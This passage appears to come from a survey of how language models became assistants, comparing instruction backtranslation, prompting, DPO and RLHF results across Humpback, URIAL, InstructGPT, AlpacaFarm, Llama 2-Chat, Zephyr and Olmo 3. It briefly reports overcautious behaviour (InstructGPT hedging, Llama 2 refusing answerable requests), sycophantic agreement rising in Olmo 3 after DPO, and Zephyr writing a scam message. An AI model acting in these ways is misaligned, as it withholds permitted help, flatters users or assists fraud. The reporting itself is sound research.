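"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started from 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and trained a copy of LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer. This model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from web pages. For a passage on removing rust from garden tools, for example, it might write "How do I get rust off my shears?"

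Many of the resulting pairs were poor because the question didn't fit or the passage read badly as an answer. The researchers trained a version of LLaMA on only the 3,200 examples and used it to grade each pair out of five. They then trained a better model on the highest-graded pairs and the original examples, and used it to grade every pair again. This second round selected 41,821 pairs, which they used to train the final model, Humpback.

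Without the grading, training on more pairs did not improve the model. The graders weren't very precise, but even a rough selection helped.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to text-davinci-003's on 805 prompts.

| Model | Size | Outside model used in training? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, supervised only | 33 billion | no | 55.0% |
| OpenAssistant with RLHF | 33 billion | no | 66.5% |
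| Humpback | 33 billion | no | 79.8% |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | yes | 89.0% |
| LIMA | 65 billion | no | 62.7% |
| Guanaco | 65 billion | no | 71.8% |
| Humpback | 65 billion | no | 83.7% |
| WizardLM | 13 billion | yes | 86.3% |

Humpback beat every other LLaMA model that hadn't learned from a stronger model, by 12 points at the largest size. But it trailed Vicuna by 9 points at equal size, and the largest LLaMA-based Humpback lost to WizardLM, a model a fifth as big that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of that deficit may come from GPT-4's bias toward answers in the style of OpenAI's models. But Humpback's web passages were about 50% longer than the original examples, which may have helped it against Guanaco. In a separate test, people also preferred Humpback to Guanaco, LIMA, text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude.

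The 3,200 starting examples came from OpenAssistant, and Li and colleagues used only answers that volunteers had ranked first. Humpback therefore depended on human preferences, and indirectly on ChatGPT if any volunteers had pasted in its answers. But the volunteers were mostly ranking human writing, so people could have collected these rankings even if RLHF had never existed. Builders could also have started with Stack Exchange answers, as LIMA's did.

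Li and colleagues also measured how fast different kinds of data improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fitted the win rate w after training on N examples to

w = α log N + C

where a larger α means that additional data helps more. Humpback's data had an α of 6.95, against 4.53 for Vicuna's, 4.43 for OpenAssistant's and 1.99 for Alpaca's. The model was still improving at 40,000 examples. A thousand examples may be enough to make an assistant, but LLaMA had more to gain from good human text, and a builder with no teacher could obtain it cheaply this way.

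### An assistant made with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did no further training. They first measured how much assistant training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2 Chat, the RLHF-trained version of Meta's Llama 2, answer 1,000 prompts. At each point in an answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the word the chat model had chosen.

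The base model ranked the RLHF model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences mostly involved words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin a refusal. When a user asked about the smallest dog breed, the two models matched on "Chihuahua" and on most of the facts that followed. Vicuna and Mistral's own assistant, both trained only with supervised fine-tuning, differed from their base models about as rarely as the RLHF model did.

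These figures understate the change, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model already has the start of an assistant's answer to continue. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the other 5% to change, and how.

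Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the change with a prompt they called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains a description of a helpful and honest assistant, adapted from one Meta used for Llama 2 Chat, and three questions with example answers. One question is about renewable energy. Another asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer includes sympathy, an explanation of the ethical problem and a suggestion of something better to do.

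GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful prompts. The table gives the average of all six scores.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Version tuned by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
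| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |

ChatGPT scored 4.75, so a prompt had apparently brought the largest Llama 2 level with it.

URIAL's score depended mostly on the style of its three example answers. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. For URIAL, Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers to be friendly, list their points and end with a summary, because they had noticed that ChatGPT often used lists, a habit they presumed it had learned from human feedback. The examples thus imitated the style of an RLHF model, and two OpenAI models judged the results. Three examples were enough to convey that style to the base model, but someone who had never seen ChatGPT might have written the plainer ones instead.

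### How URIAL fared in later tests

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench's opening and follow-up questions, with answers scored out of 10.

| Base model | Opening: URIAL | Opening: official assistant | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
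| Mistral 7B (first version) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's opening answers matched those of the official assistants only for the first two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The official assistant was clearly better for nearly every newer model. URIAL did worst on follow-up questions, partly because its examples were all single exchanges. Turning them into two-turn conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official assistant's 7.73.

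Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the benefit came from the settings used to generate text rather than from the examples. Lin and colleagues had always taken the model's most likely next token and, in their code, penalized tokens it had already used. With these settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings the base model did much worse, while the official assistant was hardly affected. A base model can evidently give a fair answer if the software stops it from wandering or repeating itself, which GPT-3 also did before Self-Instruct.

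The researchers then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000 of them. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same on opening questions, but fine-tuning did far better on follow-ups. The rebuttal therefore applies mainly to prompting, and a base model might still become a decent assistant with a small amount of supervised training.

With three examples and no fine-tuning, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on MT-Bench's opening questions, close to the 8.08 that GPT-3.5-turbo scored in the original MT-Bench study. OpenAI finished training that base model in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A strong enough base model could therefore come close to ChatGPT's standard in a single exchange without any RLHF of its own, though the prompt still borrowed ChatGPT's style.

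### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least training that would make a base model follow instructions. In their first experiment they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's roughly one thousand high-quality answers with all the instructions removed, so nothing in the training showed the model how answers depend on instructions.

They then compared it with the same base model trained on LIMA's data in the usual way. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. They repeated the test with OLMo, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, and also tried training on a single kind of task.

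| What the base model was given | Llama 2 7B wins | OLMo 7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers, without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on answers alone did nearly as well as those trained on instructions paired with answers. To explain this, the researchers gave the base models an instruction with two answers, one written for it and one written for a different instruction. Llama 2 gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after ordinary fine-tuning (77.4%). The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave some other kind of text an even higher probability. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may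 favor another request, such as one for a cake recipe. Training on answers makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing ability to match them to instructions then favors the right one.

The single-task results are stranger. A model trained only on poems could still answer in prose. Asked how US states got their names, it wrote about geographical features and early settlers. The model trained on mathematics problems also answered ordinary questions sensibly, but it usually ended with four hash signs and a number, as every answer in its training data did. Only the chess model failed, answering almost everything with a list of moves.

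Finally, Hewitt and colleagues did without training. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities for the next word. One makes stopping more likely as the answer gets longer, another penalizes words already used, and the third raises or lowers 15 particular tokens throughout. For a word w after the text x,

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the rules give one word a score 2 points below another's, its probability relative to that word falls to about 14% of what it was. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them cut this to between 10% and 16%.

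But Llama 2 7B trained on LIMA's data was a weak assistant, as its results against GPT-4 Turbo had shown, so a model that wins a quarter or even 43% of comparisons against it isn't necessarily useful. Hewitt and colleagues admit that only one of their three sample answers from the rule-based model, an explanation of kickball, is really good. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that RLHF, or even a set of instructions with answers, taught models what an instruction is.

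An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently found similar results with four other base models. They trained the models on only the answers from Alpaca (in a version rewritten by GPT-4), Dolly and LIMA. People judged most of the responses acceptable, with an average of 90% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The Gemma model won 40% of its comparisons with versions trained on both instructions and answers.

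Removing the instructions from the training data mainly made the model follow requests less precisely. When asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each one, Llama 3.1 8B put the keywords first and separated them with commas instead of semicolons. It met 69% of the requirements in a test's prompts, compared with 77% after training on complete Alpaca examples.

The models also learned when to refuse. An and colleagues added refusals to the training data, each explaining the rule behind it, and again left out the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on both requests and refusals. Like Dromedary, these models could apply a written policy to new cases without anyone comparing their answers.

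### ChatGPT's answers in the pretraining data

A skeptic could reply that many of these base models had already been trained as assistants by accident, since web text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains some of its answers. Developers may also deliberately add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, a practice that Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common. In either case, a thousand examples might only bring out assistant behavior the model had learned in pretraining, and its success would partly be due to OpenAI's RLHF.

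The base models used in the most important early tests could not have learned from ChatGPT's output, because their training text was collected before its release. GPT-3's web crawls date from 2016 to 2019, before OpenAI had any assistants. LLaMA's web crawls date from 2017 to 2020 and its Wikipedia text from the summer of 2022, so its training data could include a little text from InstructGPT models. Dromedary, Humpback, LIMA and Guanaco all started from LLaMA, so any influence ChatGPT had on them came through the people who wrote and chose the examples.

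Llama 2 is nearly as clean, since Meta gives September 2022 as the cut-off for its pretraining text. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, and Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text runs to the end of 2023, may not be. An and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about what would have happened without ChatGPT than Hewitt and colleagues' results with Llama 2. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, but the ordinary web pages in that data could still have contained ChatGPT answers.

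Comparisons don't show that newer base models are easier to turn into assistants, as we would expect if ChatGPT text in the pretraining data were the main reason base models need so little help. With the same URIAL prompt, Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 on MT-Bench, while the older Llama 2 70B averaged 7.11. Training on answers alone worked about equally well for Llama 2 and OLMo. That result is less informative than it looks, because each model was judged against a tuned version of itself, and ChatGPT text in the pretraining data could have improved both versions.

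Assistant-like behavior in a base model doesn't prove that its pretraining data contained chatbot output. Hewitt and colleagues had to make "I", "We" and "Should" less likely because Llama 2 used those words to refuse requests it should have answered. Llama 2's pretraining text ended before ChatGPT, so it probably learned to refuse from text written by people. An and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow instructions also comes from such text, including the questions and answers on Stack Exchange, which would have existed without RLHF.

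### Base models trained on very old text

The surest way to keep ChatGPT's output out of a base model's training data is to use only text written before computers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

They also wanted to keep modern ideas of an assistant out of the fine-tuning. For the first step, they made instructions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as cookbooks, encyclopedias, etiquette guides and letter-writing manuals. A recipe, for example, can be the answer to a question about how to cook a dish. At this stage, talkie's fine-tuning answers came from human writing of the period.

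The next two steps used modern assistants. The researchers generated prompts for various tasks, had talkie answer them, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. They trained talkie on these judgments using direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. Then they had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them. This last step is hard to reconcile with their description of the finished model as not relying on "modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data".

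Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from an AI inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. After this training, an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". The AI judge supplied only verdicts at that stage, but these were enough to teach a model of 1930 the layout that ChatGPT had made familiar.

Training on the old manuals alone produced a poor assistant. On instructions kept out of the training, Claude gave talkie's answers an average of 2.0 out of 5 at the start of the second step, before Claude's judgments had any effect, and 3.4 at the end. The first score is therefore the most useful one for the question of whether assistants needed RLHF.

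Talkie had handicaps besides the lack of assistant text, so its results don't show that a base model must read such text to become a good assistant. Its books and newspapers had to be scanned, and in the researchers' experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, or about 70% after some cleaning. Talkie also did worse on average than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, even after the researchers removed questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have understood. Measuring the effect of the missing assistant text would require fine-tuning both models on the same manuals.

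A cut-off of 1930 is also stricter than the question requires. It removes not only ChatGPT but also Stack Exchange, Reddit and every other written exchange on the web, all of which builders in 2023 would have had even without RLHF. The filter also let some later documents through, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has an even earlier cut-off. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text. For its instruction tuning, the researchers allowed only answers whose vocabulary came from historical source documents. This keeps out anachronistic words but not every modern habit, since an answer can follow ChatGPT's layout in the English of 1913. Luo and colleagues report reasonable performance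 on language understanding, which is much less demanding than being a useful assistant.

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude with their own old-text models as judges, so that the training involves no modern assistant. Until someone does this with a stronger base model, GPT-3 and LLaMA remain better test cases, because their training data included the ordinary web of their time and almost nothing written by an assistant.

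## What preference training added to supervised assistants

GPT-3 and LLaMA could become usable assistants with little supervised training and no preference data, but RLHF might still have made them much better. The best way to find out is to train a copy of a supervised model further on preferences and compare it with the original. OpenAI, Stanford, Meta and others did this, and preference training usually helped, though less where the supervised data was already good.

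### InstructGPT and its supervised version

In the best-known comparison, by Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points. The paper shows win rates for the versions with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters only on a graph. At all three sizes, contractors liked the PPO model best, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3.

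To check whether the model had only learned the contractors' own tastes, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. Their rankings were similar to the first group's.

A more serious problem is that the PPO model was trained with more data and computing than the supervised model. RLHF added tens of thousands of prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues' figures imply that it took about 12 times as much computing as the supervised training. The result shows that RLHF improved a supervised model, but not that OpenAI would have done worse by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

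RLHF also made InstructGPT worse in some ways. PPO lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining text back in, but the model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two tests of reading comprehension. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility, and the researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to do the same.

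### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

In November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO. Customers could then make a rougher comparison between that model and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning. Scale AI tested both models soon afterwards.

In one test, the models labeled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labeled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 had been with examples. So text-davinci-002 could do the task but needed examples, which text-davinci-003 mostly didn't. This fits Leike's remark that people rated the newer model higher although it was not fundamentally more capable.

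Text-davinci-003 usually rhymed when asked for a rhyming poem, while text-davinci-002 largely failed to. Scale's human evaluators also preferred the newer model's explanations of its labels about 75% of the time, in a sample of 100. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

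Scale was not a neutral tester, because it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the comparison on its own software product. The two models may also have had different training data. Both had learned from human preferences, so the test can't show how much worse a model performs without preference training.

### AlpacaFarm: one LLaMA model, several methods

Some people questioned whether reinforcement learning mattered when it emerged that only text-davinci-003 had used it, because text-davinci-002 already worked well without it. *AlpacaFarm*, from the Stanford group behind Alpaca, tested this on one base model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

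The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and crowd workers chose the better one, at a total cost of $3,000. The researchers then used these choices in several ways:

- The simplest was to fine-tune the model on the preferred answer from each pair, with no reward model. They called this "binary FeedME", after OpenAI's method.
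- In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks one. The model itself doesn't change, but with n at 1,024, every reply takes 1,024 attempts.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers picked in this way, so that it needs only one attempt afterwards.
- PPO trains the model against the reward model, as in InstructGPT.

Crowd workers compared the results with text-davinci-003's answers to 805 instructions. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, or 0.9 for untuned LLaMA.

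| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples (Alpaca) | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| … then fine-tuned on preferred answers | 37.9% |
| … then expert iteration | 45.7% |
| … with best-of-1,024 sampling | 50.7% |
| … then PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised training accounts for 38 of the 49 points between untuned LLaMA and the PPO model, and PPO accounts for the other 11. The PPO model should beat the supervised one about 61% of the time by the formula behind Elo ratings, a smaller advantage than InstructGPT's 73%. One likely reason is that the supervised model learned from text-davinci-003's answers, so it already had some of the benefit of OpenAI's RLHF. The researchers also had far fewer comparisons than OpenAI.

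The table helps answer the question that InstructGPT left open. Five times as many demonstrations did not improve the model, but 10,000 comparisons did. At least here, people's choices added something that more demonstrations of the same kind did not, though better demonstrations might have.

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone didn't help either, which suggests that much of the value of a comparison comes from the rejected answer. This isn't a fair test of OpenAI's FeedME, which kept only top-rated samples, because the better of two answers can still be bad.

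### How much of the gain was length?

PPO also more than doubled the average length of answers in *AlpacaFarm*, from 278 characters to 637. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the supervised model named them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each item.

The crowd workers tended to prefer longer answers, which helped the PPO model score slightly higher than ChatGPT after the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. The PPO model won 55.1% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT won 52.9%. In a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

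In *Building LLM Reasoners*, a 2026 lecture, Durrett describes an experiment on an older preference dataset in which a shift to longer outputs accounted for 85% of the improvement in reward during PPO training. The 85% refers to the reward model's scores, not people's opinions of the answers. Durrett adds that the effect is weaker with today's much larger datasets.

Longer answers can be more informative. Scale found that the additional text in text-davinci-003's summaries usually contained something important. But supervised models also write longer answers if they are trained on long demonstrations. This is at least part of why training on LIMA's long human-written answers, or on the thousand longest answers in Alpaca's data, worked well. So supervised training could probably have provided some of what RLHF added in 2022 and 2023 at a lower cost.

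### Llama 2-Chat and the case for judging over writing

Meta relied on preferences much more heavily. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company trained its chat model on 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 new comparisons, about 51 per demonstration. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human preference, the comparisons would have cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model, and rated how much better it was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each round of training changed how the assistant wrote, and a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, so Meta kept collecting new comparisons in weekly batches. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. The first four used only rejection sampling, which *AlpacaFarm* calls expert iteration,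 and the fifth added PPO.

Rejection sampling had barely helped in AlpacaFarm. It worked better for Meta, perhaps because Meta had over a hundred times as many comparisons and repeated the process with new ones. However, the third version got worse at rhyming, and Meta had to bring back the best answers from earlier versions to fix it.

Meta plotted the gains over the supervised model as win rates against ChatGPT. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety only with the third RLHF version. GPT-4, a judge less likely to be biased toward Meta's model, preferred the final version's answers more than 60% of the time. Human raters favored Llama 2-Chat by a smaller margin. On about 4,000 prompts, none about programming or reasoning, they preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, with ties in the rest.

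Many of Meta's researchers had begun the project in favor of demonstrations. They changed their minds partly after examining 180 prompts and finding that the supervised model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. *Llama 2* gives three reasons why it is better to have people judge answers than write them:

- Annotators write with varying skill, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns from the careless ones too. A reward model soon learns to give such answers low scores.
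- A model that imitates people can't write better than the best of them, but people can recognize an answer that they couldn't have written, much as someone who can't paint can still judge a painting.
- People are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them.

The second reason is the strongest, and it matters more as models improve. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, it can learn little from their demonstrations. The first reason is weaker, because a builder can also discard careless demonstrations, as LIMA's builders did. As for consistency, judgments also vary a good deal. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the two were nearly equal.

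The experiments in *Llama 2* don't establish its claim that RLHF is the fundamental cause of language models' superior writing. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, so nobody knows what a few hundred thousand good ones would have achieved. A model trained to imitate a stronger model also isn't limited by what human annotators can write.

### Zephyr: preferences from GPT-4

Three months after Llama 2, a Hugging Face team obtained much of the same benefit without hiring annotators. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B in two stages, using OpenAI's models in both.

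Supervised fine-tuning used about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. After an earlier attempt with a larger set, the model tended to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car.

The second stage used 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had scored every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which other researchers had introduced that May.

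DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. Let p be the model in training and p₀ a frozen copy of the supervised model it started from. If a is the preferred answer to prompt x and b the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( β log [p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)] )

The first fraction compares the model's current probability of giving the preferred answer with its probability at the start of training. The second does the same for the rejected answer. Training lowers the loss by raising the first fraction relative to the second. The constant β, which was 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how strongly the model is held to its starting point. As before, σ is the logistic function.

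At the start, p and p₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/148 as likely, the logarithms become 5 and −5, the quantity in the outer brackets is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. For an answer of 200 tokens, a 148-fold increase requires making each token only about 2.5% more likely.

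This is the reward-model loss from InstructGPT with a different expression for the reward. RLHF seeks a model that earns a high reward r without drifting far from p₀. Mathematically, the best such model is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The remaining terms give the DPO loss. Durrett points out that a pair affects training more when the model currently ranks it wrongly. In *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated tests, DPO and PPO both had a win rate of 46.8%.

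### What the second stage did for Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways to see which steps mattered. GPT-4 judged the results, and the AlpacaEval column gives wins against text-davinci-003.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised, then more supervised training on GPT-4's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
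| Supervised, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr (three passes of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

DPO couldn't replace the supervised stage. Without that stage, the model never properly learned the conversation format and filled its replies with the markers that separate speakers. After supervised training, one pass of DPO improved the MT-Bench score but left AlpacaEval almost unchanged. The final model improved on both. The paper calls preference learning "critical", which seems too strong because supervised training alone had already produced most of the model's score.

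The third row is more informative. Training the model to imitate the top-rated answers made it worse, while DPO improved it by using the same answers paired with inferior ones. AlpacaFarm had found a similar result with human preferences.

One of the paper's examples, which the researchers picked to show Zephyr's strengths, illustrates the kind of improvement DPO made. A startup invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in its second. The supervised model put the total at $16,000, and Zephyr correctly answered $12,000. But when a follow-up question added a third year at $2,000, Zephyr still gave a total of $12,000.

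Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than the largest Llama 2-Chat (7.34 to 6.86), a model ten times its size trained on over a million human comparisons. However, GPT-4 both supplied the preference data for training Zephyr and judged its answers, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it. Zephyr also had a newer base model. Its developers aimed only for helpfulness, and when asked to write a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

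### Preference labels without people

Zephyr needed no new human labels, but it depended indirectly on OpenAI's human preference data. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its demonstrations and GPT-4 supplied its preference labels, and OpenAI had trained both models with RLHF. Zephyr shows that by late 2023 a developer could copy the second and third steps of InstructGPT as cheaply as Alpaca had copied InstructGPT's results.

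GPT-4's preference labels were somewhat less effective than people's. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the model's answers to text-davinci-003's 44% of the time before PPO, 50% after PPO with GPT-4's labels, and 55% after PPO with human labels, so GPT-4's labels gave about half the gain. The comparison favored the human labels, because the same small pool of crowd workers supplied them and judged the final answers. In Meta's tests, GPT-4 predicted annotators' choices about helpfulness 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the company's own reward model.

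A model that judges answers for preference training may not need RLHF itself. Dromedary, trained without RLHF, was nearly as good as ChatGPT at picking the harmless answer from a pair. But that test was small and measured only harmlessness, and "Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" didn't try a judge without RLHF.

### Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and other open recipes

The leading fully open recipes, whose developers publish the training data as well as the model, now get nearly all their preference data from models. Tülu 3 (2024) was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, as in DeepSeek-R1. For the DPO stage, an LLM judge rated answers from a range of models, much as GPT-4 had for Zephyr. Lambert's rough figures are a million prompts for each of the first two stages and 10,000 to 100,000 for the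 third. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which applies the Tülu 3 recipe to a different base model, reports consistent gains from the reinforcement learning stage.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer recipe for training a reasoning model, in which people don't compare answers at any stage. For supervised fine-tuning, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the answers to more than two million prompts, and automatic checks removed many of the wrong ones.

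Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, made Olmo 3 worse. So its developers paired each of these answers with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and used the pairs for DPO. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a person or an LLM judge rate either one. DPO on these pairs improved Olmo 3, which again suggests that a model can learn something from the contrast between two answers that it does not learn from imitating the better one.

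The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, programming and precise instruction following, and an LLM judge scored answers to open-ended prompts, such as general chat.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model scored after each stage.

| Test | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
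| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

After supervised training, DPO brought most of the further improvement in chat and programming, and reinforcement learning brought most of it in following precise instructions, where a program can check the answer. Each stage built on the one before, so the scores don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have achieved alone. Supervised training on other models' answers had again produced most of the overall improvement.

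*Olmo 3* notes that developers had mainly thought of preference tuning as a way to match human values. The paper instead uses it to make a model more capable, and human preferences enter only indirectly. For instance, R1 wrote the answers to Olmo 3's chat prompts, and R1's own training had ended with a short stage of preference rewards. Many of those prompts came from WildChat, a dataset of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

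Preference data from models can have side effects, just as data from OpenAI's contractors did. The conversational version of Olmo 3 was trained on 125,000 preference pairs from the large and small Qwen models and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less of this behavior than training only on the Qwen pairs.

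Developers haven't settled on one order for the stages of post-training. Apertus 1.5, a recent open model examined in *Represented but misread*, went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. An experimental version of Olmo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. People still write some of the training data for tasks that existing models handle poorly. Lambert's current examples are professional work in healthcare and law.

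## Would open assistants have come without RLHF?

An open assistant could depend on RLHF models in five ways. Its builders could train it on those models' answers, on prompts from their users, or on their judgments of answers. Its base model could also have been trained on text they generated, and its builders could follow their example. The table shows which of these applied to each system. It counts judgments only if they were used in training, since GPT-4 or ChatGPT was also used to evaluate most of these assistants. It leaves out Llama 2-Chat, for which Meta collected its own preference data.

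| System | Answers | Users' prompts | Verdicts | Text in pretraining | Example followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | no | no | no | no | InstructGPT |
| Unnatural Instructions | possibly, through text-davinci-002 | no | no | no | InstructGPT |
| Alpaca | yes | no (the teacher wrote them) | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
| Vicuna | yes | yes | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
| LIMA | no | no | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
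| Dolly 2.0 | no | no | no | no | ChatGPT |
| Guanaco | possibly some | no | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
| Dromedary | a few phrases | no | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
| Humpback | possibly some | no | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
| URIAL with Llama 2 | only their style | no | no | almost none | ChatGPT |
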